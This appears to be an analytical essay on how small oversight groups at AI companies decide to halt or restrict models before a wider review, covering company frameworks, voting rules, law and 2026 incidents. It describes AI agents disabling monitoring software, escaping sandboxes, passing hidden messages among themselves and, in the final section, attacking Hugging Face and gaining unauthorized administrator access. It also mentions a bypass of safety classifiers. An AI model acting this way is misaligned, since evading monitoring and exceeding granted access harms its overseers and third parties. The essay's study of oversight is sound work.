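# How small oversight groups decide to halt or restrict an AI system before a wider review

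## What an interim decision is and why a small group takes it

An interim decision is a temporary order to stop or limit an AI system, which a small group gives before a larger body has reviewed the evidence. The group may be a safety committee inside the company that built the system, a committee of the company's board, or a team that handles incidents. The order holds until the larger body confirms, changes or reverses it. Courts, aviation regulators and clinical trial oversight committees have used such orders for decades. The practice is new in AI, and companies publish little about how their groups vote.

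Suppose a test at an AI company shows, on a Friday afternoon, that a new model switched off the software that monitors it in 3 runs out of 50, apparently to finish a task faster. Nobody yet knows why. Several hundred employees already use the model every day, further training is under way, and the company plans to release the model to customers in ten days. The full board meets in two weeks. Until then, the five people who hold the company's authority over safety between board meetings must decide what happens to the model. Doing nothing is also a decision, because employees would go on using the model and the release would go ahead four days before the board meets.

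The five people are the oversight group, the small body that decides first. The board is the wider body, which later confirms, changes or reverses that decision. In other cases, a regulator may be the wider body. An interim halt is a stop to training, testing, internal use or release that lasts until the wider body decides. A restriction is a lesser measure, such as removing the model's internet access, limiting who may use it, or delaying its release.

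Restrictions can be fine-grained. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, recommends that developers build the capacity to quickly cut off access for some or all users and to some or all of a model's functions. In one of its scenarios, the developer caps the number of prompts per hour for several months while it sets up better tracking. But a restriction only works if the company can tell the affected users or functions apart from the rest. According to Perez (2026) in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, a US government order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

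### What a group can halt, and what halting costs

Training is technically the easiest thing to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) designs safeguards for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. It describes pausing a single training run as uncomplicated. The delay comes from getting permission. A pause mostly leaves computers idle and makes training finish later, since developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from one.

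A test may itself be dangerous if it gives a model powerful tools and a reason to attack something. But tests also produce the evidence that the board will want in two weeks, and if a halt stops all testing, the board will have no more to go on than the five people had on Friday.

Stopping internal use takes away a tool that employees work with, and the disruption grows as a company comes to rely on the model for its own research. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that internal use can be harmful even though no customer is involved, because an intruder could steal the model, the developers could misuse it themselves, and a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control even before its training ended. Postponing a release takes away little that outsiders already have, because nobody yet depends on the product. The company bears most of the loss, in revenue and in its position against competitors.

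Halting an AI system is usually most disruptive when it is already running as a service, because customers have built their own work around it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that if society came to depend on a powerful AI system, anyone with access to its shutdown mechanism could abuse the threat of using it. They take this as a reason not to build systems whose surprise shutdown would cause widespread harm.

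Stopping can also be dangerous. Perez observes that a red button stops an escalator at little risk to the riders, but abruptly stopping a chemical plant can release heat and pressure that the running process was containing, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools, such as sending email or running code) pose some of the same problems. An agent cut off mid-task leaves behind scheduled jobs and half-finished instructions, and halting it cannot take back the messages it has sent or the payments it has made.

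So the five people on Friday face several decisions, which they can make separately. They might keep the tests going in an isolated setting, remove the model's tools for employees, let training finish, and postpone the release.

### Why a few people decide first

The most obvious reason for a small group to take an interim decision is speed. A board with outside members may need days to assemble and longer to understand a technical finding. Hastings-Woodhouse's design ties authority to the length of the pause. Any member of the technical staff may halt a training run at once. That person might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams, and if the threat looks credible, the matter goes to the board within several more hours. The board makes the final decision on whether to resume. Requiring senior approval so early also limits sabotage, since someone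 who raised false alarms to slow the project down could delay it by an hour rather than a month. An oversight group belongs between the engineer and the board in this process, because it can act faster than a board but not as fast as one engineer.

Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. The Friday result may describe a way around the company's security, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Critch and Krueger also worry that the system itself might find out. A committee member who suspects that a model is unsafe may hesitate to propose shutting it down, because if the proposal fails, the model could learn of it and make a later shutdown harder. They were writing about future systems in 2020, but the scenario is easier to picture now that a model may have access to the internal messages of the company debating it.

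The need for expertise may also keep the group small. Somebody has to judge whether 3 runs out of 50 point to a flaw in the model or in the test, and general knowledge of machine learning may not be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Perhaps only a handful of people can interpret the Friday result properly, and most of them probably work for the company that trained the model.

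The group that is quickest and best informed is also likely to lack independence from management. Its members may report to the managers whose release they would delay. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that without strong safeguards, an organization's incentives will favor people who make less cautious assessments. Having only five members does not protect a group from those incentives.

A small group also has a narrow range of views. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which counseled the US President on nuclear energy, about using the atomic bomb against Japan. The panel reached a consensus, but petitions and reports from that year show that many scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, disagreed with it. The panel's consensus was therefore poor evidence of what the wider profession thought. Critch and Krueger point to a related danger, groupthink,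 which can set in when a process pushes people toward agreement more than toward the truth.

The remaining loss from using a small group is legitimacy. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which Hastings-Woodhouse draws on, separated estimating how large a risk is from deciding how much risk is worth taking for what benefit. Technical experts have a good claim to the first task. The second involves value judgments, and it affects employees, customers and strangers who had no say in choosing the five people who decide. This is much of the reason to make their decision temporary. The small group can decide quickly, and the wider body can later supply the authority the small group lacks, though a board that management dominates would not add much.

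### False stops and missed dangers

An oversight group can make a mistake by halting a system that was safe enough to continue (a false stop) or by letting one continue that it should have halted (a missed danger).

Both errors occur even with the simplest stopping device. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell and became caught at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts train station. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Transit operators also have reason to fear the opposite error, because a prankster who presses the button can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority for a time did not publicize its escalator buttons for that reason, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

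There is some evidence on missed dangers in AI, but very little on false stops. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reports of harm from a public database of AI incidents. Of the 1,213 reports he kept, roughly 80 percent involved no stop. Not all of these were failures of judgment, because in some cases nobody had the technical means or the authority to stop the system. The database covers only harms, so it cannot be used to measure how often people halted harmless systems.

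A group making a temporary decision should weigh the risks of stopping a safe model and running a dangerous one differently from a group making a final decision. Suppose the five people put the chance that the model is dangerous at one in ten. That would be a weak reason to abandon the model permanently, but it may be enough to suspend it for two weeks, because a mistaken suspension loses the company two weeks of use, while wrongly letting the model run may cause permanent harm. Engineers can also use the two weeks to repeat the test and look for the cause. Aviation regulators reason in much the same way. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the type's second crash, on preliminary evidence and before any finding of cause, and it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so.

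This argument is a good one, but it leans on some assumptions that can fail.

- The halt has to end. The regulator's order on the 737 MAX set no date for the return of the aircraft, and it stayed in force for twenty months, until the regulator had specified the repairs that each plane needed. In that case the long halt was probably right, since the aircraft had a real design flaw. Had the fear been unfounded, though, a halt that everyone called temporary would have been a very costly false stop.

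- The costs have to end with it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The blowout itself may account for part of this, but clearly an industry does not always resume where it left off.

- The danger has to be one that could strike before the wider body meets. If the five people fear only what customers might do with the model, postponing the release removes the danger until the board decides, and taking the model away from employees adds nothing.

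- Halts have to be fairly rare. A single false stop is cheap, but Critch and Krueger note that overseers who shut a system down too often make it useless, and the parties who share control of it may then see no point in sharing.

The first two assumptions depend partly on how the order is written. Perez proposes that a public agency ordering an emergency halt should state its reasons and the conditions for resuming. Under this proposal, the order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed afresh that the halt was necessary, and the parties affected would get a prompt review. US clean-air law already has a similar time limit. The environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order where going to court first is impracticable, but the order lasts sixty days at most. The same terms would suit a company's oversight group, but the expiry date needs care. If a halt lapses on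 day ten and the board doesn't meet until day fourteen, the model can restart without anybody having decided that it should.

### Votes, and whether they bind

Groups like this use a few terms from committee procedure when they vote. A majority is more than half of the votes, or at least three when all five members vote. A supermajority is a larger share that the rules set in advance, such as four out of five. Unanimity means every voting member agrees. A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for the vote to count. Recusal is a member's withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict of interest, such as having led the training of the model in question. A veto is one member's power to block what the others want.

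Requiring unanimity to halt the model lets any one of the five people keep it running, while requiring unanimity to continue lets any one of them halt it. Critch and Krueger think it could make sense to require full consensus before shutting down some systems and to let any overseer shut down others alone. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for low-risk, reversible decisions and supermajorities for weightier ones that may be irreversible, such as resuming training after a pause. On that principle, stopping a model should take fewer votes than restarting it.

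Absences and recusals can also prevent a decision. Suppose two of the five members can't be reached, and a third recuses herself because she led the training. If the quorum is three, the remaining two cannot hold a valid vote, and the model keeps running unless the rules provide for this situation.

A group's vote may be a recommendation to whoever makes the decision, or a binding decision that others must follow until the wider body says otherwise. California's rules for oil refineries make this distinction. Perez explains that any employee may recommend shutting down a unit, but the qualified operator in charge has the power to order it. In some cases, the decision-maker must respond to a recommendation but does not have to accept it. The US Department of Energy has this duty toward the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an expert body of up to five members. By contrast, the five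 commissioners who head the Nuclear Regulatory Commission make safety policies that bind reactor operators.

AI companies have both kinds. OpenAI, for example, has a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to management and a board-level Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. Outside assessors look for the advisory kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published safety policies, includes a criterion for having a committee that advises management on decisions involving risk. It gave one company 10 percent, noting that the company has many such councils but that its policy mentions only "appropriate" governance bodies without naming them. A reader of such a policy cannot tell who would meet on the Friday or whether their vote would be binding. If the five people can only advise, the interim decision belongs to the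 executive who receives their advice, who may well also be responsible for the release date.

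## Who holds the power to stop a model

At most large AI companies, the chief executive largely decides whether to release a model or hold it back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the published policies of most of the twelve developers it assessed give the board little role in challenging that decision. The policies also focus on what has to happen before a release. Perez examined the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and found that none requires the developer to build a way to interrupt a model that is already running.

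### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on risks of severe harm, divides the work among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership," meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the board oversees the process. The April 2025 version was still the one Perez examined in October 2026.

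OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three capabilities that might lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each capability has a High and a Critical level. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a stricter standard.

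OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) works from two reports. The first, a Capabilities Report, gives the model's test results. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could come about, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk, which favors restrictions over full halts.

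Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair, and since members serve one-year terms, it decides every year whom to keep. It can also make decisions without the SAG. The framework says the group has no power to "filibuster," so a slow or divided SAG cannot hold up a release by failing to reach a view. For the same reason, the SAG cannot impose an interim halt on its own authority. It does have the final say on a few preliminary matters, such as whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. This power is significant because a model outside the framework never reaches the later steps.

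The framework does not name the SAG's members, set a quorum, or specify how many votes a recommendation needs. Its only rule for settling disagreements is that the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. The chair can therefore break ties, but nothing in the framework obliges the chair to follow a majority, so the chair could recommend that Leadership proceed even if most members favored a halt. OpenAI commits to recording the SAG's decision and reasoning, but the framework does not require the record to show how members were split. Employees can request a summary of the recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information.

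OpenAI has a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example because the company's understanding of a model's safety has changed. The SAG then processes the report urgently, and its chair coordinates with Leadership on any immediate response. The procedure has no deadline, does not let the chair stop a model alone, and does not automatically stop the model while the group deliberates. How well it would work at short notice depends on whether the right people can reach each other, which a company can test with drills. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI gave drills a lower priority and chose instead to continuously attack its own safeguards to find weaknesses.

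The framework would not clearly cover the Friday result, in which the model switched off its monitoring software. OpenAI classes such behavior as "undermining safeguards," a research topic rather than one of the three tracked capabilities. If the model had already reached the High or Critical level in a tracked capability, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards hold up against the new behavior. Otherwise, the framework requires no particular response. The SAG could still recommend a change in internal practice, and Leadership could still order a halt, but neither would have to act by Monday.

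OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, explaining how the company meets its obligations in California and the European Union. The document does not change the chain of decision, and it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of deployment governance. But it adds some material relevant to an interim decision.

- Its threshold for serious harm is much lower. The risks it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so an event could matter under this document and fall far short of severe harm under the other.

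- OpenAI has to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A group meeting in a hurry could use such a list, because somebody would have worked out in calmer circumstances what ought to reopen the question.

- The company has an incident response plan, under which teams investigate a safety incident and contain it if necessary. The framework does not identify who on those teams may take a model offline, or at what point they must involve the SAG.

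- The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's most capable models in the EU, oversees these risks for EU purposes. A model on sale in Europe therefore has a second board with some responsibility for it, though the framework does not explain what happens if the two boards disagree.

### The committee that can halt a release

Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the SSC can review Leadership's decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. The committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted several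 conditions.

Several of these conditions concern safety. The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit's board and can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On questions of safety and security, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not on the company's board but can attend its meetings as an observer.

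The strongest measure listed in the conditions is halting a release. It is uncertain whether the SSC could also order the company to suspend a training run or take a model away from its own employees. In the Friday example, the SSC could clearly postpone the launch, which is ten days away, but it might have to rely on Leadership to deal with the several hundred employees using the model in the meantime.

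The independence of the wider body is a weak point. At the time of the reorganization, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the for-profit company. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not also sit on the company's board. Even then, if the Foundation's board reviewed an SSC decision to halt a release, most of the reviewers would also be directors of the company losing revenue from the halt. Their duty to put the mission first on safety questions is meant to address this conflict, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had done so. The overlap's one advantage is that shared directors know the business and need less time to understand what a halt would disrupt.

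The SSC had only four members in late 2025, three of whom sat on both boards. A committee of four can tie two to two. If one member recuses, two of the remaining three votes make a majority. If another is unavailable, the remaining two must agree, and they may not make a quorum. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks specifies a quorum, a vote threshold or a tie-break for the committee.

A committee can lose expertise as well as a vote when a member is recused. If the only specialist on a committee of four steps aside because of a tie to the company or a rival, the other three must rely on the company's explanation of the evidence. A committee could limit this loss by letting a recused member answer technical questions without voting, or by naming alternates in advance.

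### Anthropic

At Anthropic, a designated officer shares in the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored a version of the company's policy under which staff sent their reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They then reported their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping this position filled.

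The study gave Anthropic 75 percent for having such an officer, the highest score of any company, but could not determine whether the officer makes decisions or advises and challenges the person who does. If the officer and the chief executive must both approve a release, either can block it, but if the officer only advises, the chief executive can go ahead alone. Staff could report violations of the policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic committed to a process for taking complaints about the officer's own conduct to board members.

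Under the earlier policy, if Anthropic found that a model needed stronger safeguards and could not put them in place immediately, it also had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The policy did not specify whether that meant a halt or some lesser restriction.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The policy describes its commitments on internal governance as similar to the old ones. The company's promises about what it will do when a model is dangerous changed more. Previously, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses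 and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has kept some commitments that depend on what competitors do. Perez counts three competitor scenarios in the policy, and in two of them the company commits to delaying development and deployment as needed.

The argument about competitors has some force for a long pause, in which a company might lose its place at the frontier. It is much weaker for an interim halt of a week or two, which would rarely change who leads the industry. After the rewrite, fewer written rules require a stop, so the decision to stop a model depends more on judgment. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. The clarification does not specify who at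 the company may make that decision.

Judgment is also replacing measurement in the tests themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective assessments than it would like. When a test doesn't give a clear result, the outcome may depend on who decides.

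Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for an external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which set out the company's view of how dangerous its models are. It also approves the company's choice of outside reviewers and receives regular briefings. None of this lets the Trust stop a model, but access to outside review puts it in a better position to question an interim decision than if it heard only management's account.

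### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers are less precise about who decides. Google DeepMind's framework mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" but does not make clear whether they advise or oversee. According to Perez, the framework's only response to an unacceptable risk is to withhold the model from deployment, and it does not cover models already in use.

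Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it was the only company to designate risk owners explicitly. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the officer's duties are not clear from the policy. An older Microsoft standard, from 2022, addresses stopping a live system more directly. Perez reports that under this standard, developers must make sure the people overseeing a system understand when and how to interrupt it. If evidence shows the system is unfit for its purpose, developers must stop promoting that use and then either fix the problem or discontinue the system.

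Meta mentions a leadership team and commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. An oversight group applying that test would have to assess other companies' models as well as its own, which is hard to do in a couple of days. xAI says that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable," which permits a shutdown but does not require one.

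The table compares these arrangements. A dash marks a point the table does not cover, but the company may still have a rule on it and may even publish that rule.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can review or overrule | Membership | Quorum and vote threshold | Tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | SSC can review and can halt a release; the board can reverse decisions | SAG terms and method of appointment published, but no names in the framework | None in either framework | SAG chair decides for the SAG; none given for the SSC |
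| Anthropic (decision-makers as in its policy before 2026) | Staff, through written reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board receives the decisions; the Trust can request outside review | Decision-makers identified by office | — | — |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed governance bodies, role unclear | — | — | — | — | — |
| Microsoft | — | Designated senior executives | — | — | — | — |
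| Meta | Company leaders from several disciplines | — | — | — | — | — |
| xAI | — | — | — | — | — | — |

G42, a smaller AI developer based in Abu Dhabi, publicly lists the four positions on its Frontier AI Governance Board: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. With four members, the board could tie on a vote.

### How outside assessors score these arrangements

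*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measured the twelve policies against 65 criteria, one of which covers "go/no-go" decisions about whether to proceed with a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 each scored 75 percent for explaining when a model may be deployed, who decides and on what basis. Four other companies, including Google DeepMind, scored at least 50 percent. xAI and Cohere scored 10 percent because their protocols were vague. Go/no-go protocols were the strongest part of the companies' decision-making rules.

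These scores apply to an orderly decision before a release, and companies did worse on the criteria that matter more in an emergency. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each scored 10 percent or less on procedures for escalating a problem, and Anthropic scored 50 percent. The highest score any company received for a policy of stopping development when it cannot put adequate safeguards in place was 50 percent, which four companies reached, including OpenAI. OpenAI commits to halting development at the Critical level, but it lost credit because it does not address withdrawing a model it has already released.

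OpenAI received 90 percent for having an advisory committee but 50 percent for having a body that can challenge management. The assessors pointed to the provision that lets Leadership decide without the SAG. For oversight by a board committee, OpenAI received 90 percent and Anthropic 25 percent. Anthropic scored highest on governance as a whole, with 49 percent, followed by OpenAI (35), Microsoft (25), xAI (16), Meta (15) and Google DeepMind (12). A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent.

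These scores are limited evidence because the assessors checked only whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. They scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the 2026 rewrite. The go/no-go criterion also doesn't cover voting rules, since OpenAI scored 75 percent on it with a framework that has no quorum or vote threshold. A high score is therefore evidence that a company has named a decision-maker, but not that the company could still reach a decision if a member were missing or the vote were split.

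### What the law asks

Legislators have so far done little to specify who inside a company may stop a model. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies. He looked for a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the capacity to halt. Seven contain at least one of these in binding form: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean statutes and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

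Only the EU AI Act, one of the Korean statutes and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system while it is operating. The other four laws target a service or its use. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the license of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Vietnam's law comes closest to a general emergency rule. After a serious incident, developers and providers must take technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible agency can also require a suspension or recall.

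Perez's count leaves out laws on activities that merely use AI, such as the vehicle codes that let a state suspend a self-driving car company's permit. He does not claim to have covered every jurisdiction, and some of the laws he counted are not yet in force. A broader survey would find more powers to stop AI products, but probably not many more that apply to a general-purpose model inside the company that built it.

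California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use internally. Both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The laws exempt behavior in a test designed to provoke it, so whether the company would have to report the Friday result would depend partly on how its engineers set up the test. Neither law gives anyone the authority to interrupt the model during or after such an incident.

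SB 53 may still affect internal decisions indirectly. A company that violates its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, though what counts as a violation is unclear. OpenAI's framework under this law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes a role for the SAG's recommendations. If Leadership approved a release without consulting the SAG, a prosecutor might argue that the company departed from its published process. OpenAI could answer that its other framework expressly allows this. A company can reduce this legal risk by promising less, so the law may discourage detailed voting rules.

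The EU AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk, based on their use, to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. The provider must build this in, and the organization using the system assigns the people who may trigger the stop. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

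Developers can show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and, if not, to keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it as necessary. But as Perez notes, the company itself still decides what is acceptable.

On September 29, 2026, the US President and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House accord on advanced AI. It recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. This is the US government's most direct statement about what bodies an AI company should have. But the accord is voluntary and does not address halting a system. A company could follow the committee recommendation by creating one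 that receives reports but has no power to act on them.

Some bills that have not become law would go further. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to describe in advance when they would carry out a full shutdown and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents.

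The closest thing to an interim halt appears in a California companion chatbot bill that did not become law. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop responding until a human moderator reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. The halt would have begun automatically, without a vote.

### Who has stopped AI systems in practice

Perez's study of AI incidents gives some idea of who stops harmful systems. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, 241 ended in a stop. The largest group, 76, were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product. Government agencies stopped 58 systems, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Automatic cutoffs inside the system stopped the remaining 32. Examples of private decisions include Microsoft taking its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began to produce racist posts,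 and Uber suspending its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

Harmful systems stop most often because a company decides to stop them, although this happened in only about 6 percent of the incidents. Perez asked whether a stop had been possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

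The proportions change for agentic systems, which for Perez include self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 agentic cases. Of those 30, 23 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the finding has little bearing on language models and is weak evidence that companies building AI agents should worry more about the off switch than about who may use it.

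Perez worked from a May 2026 copy of the database and used 80 of its entries to develop his coding instructions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the rest independently. He dropped 187 entries in which AI was incidental to the harm. The models' classifications matched about 80 percent of the time on what had stopped a system and about 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible.

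These figures are less impressive than they seem, because most incidents involved no stop, so two coders could agree often just by choosing the most common answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.46 and 0.32. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had set in advance, and he decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification in five.

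The finding that authority is missing more often than technology depends on a choice in Perez's coding instructions, which classify deepfakes and similar content as problems of missing law. Perez reasons that victims mainly lack a legal remedy that works across borders, but he acknowledges that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible either. Another researcher might therefore have classified many of these cases as problems of missing technology. His rules also exclude withdrawals that come after the harm is complete, which lowers the number of stops. The data also omit any halt that an oversight group orders before a model harms anyone, if the company does not disclose it.

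## What AI companies did in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training, testing or releases for safety reasons, and a US government order took two of Anthropic's models out of use for more than two weeks. The companies usually explained what they had stopped and why, but said much less about who had made the decision.

### Two delays described in court

The best evidence of a small group using its powers is court testimony by Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's SSC. He testified on May 12, 2026, in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates that tracks OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general, quotes the transcript. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." On many other occasions, it had delayed a model by asking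 for information or more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

A single member may therefore be able to delay a release by asking for more data, much as a formal request can, without needing a majority. This works only if the company waits for the answer. The SAG cannot delay a release this way because Leadership does not have to wait for it.

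Kolter's account doesn't show whether the SSC could have forced either delay, because he described requests that the company accepted. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked for little. Not For Private Gain points out that the public lacks details about when and why the SSC used its powers. The two delays may have happened before 2026. By "formally," Kolter may have meant that the members voted, but he could equally have meant that the chair sent a letter.

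### A halt ordered from outside

On June 12, a month after Kolter testified, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreign nationals on its own staff. Anthropic withdrew both from everyone. According to a news report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The two were the same model with different safeguards. Perez explains that Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with classifiers, automatic filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

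The government's stated reason was that somebody had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. It disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

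The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, then made Fable available worldwide again on July 1, ending a nineteen-day withdrawal. Perez thinks this return of access was better designed than most laws on stopping AI, because it depended on evidence and happened in stages. The halt was much less orderly, and the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. An executive order on advanced AI, signed a week earlier, did not specify who could halt a model and expressly did not authorize mandatory approval before release.

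OpenAI faced similar pressure that month. It delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, although the request was based only on voluntary agreements. OpenAI released the model in July.

Because the order to Anthropic came from outside the company, both sides argued in public. The government named a flaw, Anthropic disputed its importance, and anyone could compare the flaw with the eventual fix. When a company halts its own model, any such argument usually happens in private.

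### The advice not to stop

While Anthropic dealt with this order, OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what a program can reach. Not For Private Gain has reconstructed what happened, largely from OpenAI's disclosures.

- In May, models in training learned to exploit their environment and get onto the internet without permission. Agents that should have been isolated from one another began leaving messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages but did not understand their significance.

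- On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to the cyber evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required."

- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, and it resumed the cyber evaluations on July 7. The agents found another way to communicate within days.

- Over a weekend in mid-July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on its production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

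Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and announced this on July 21.

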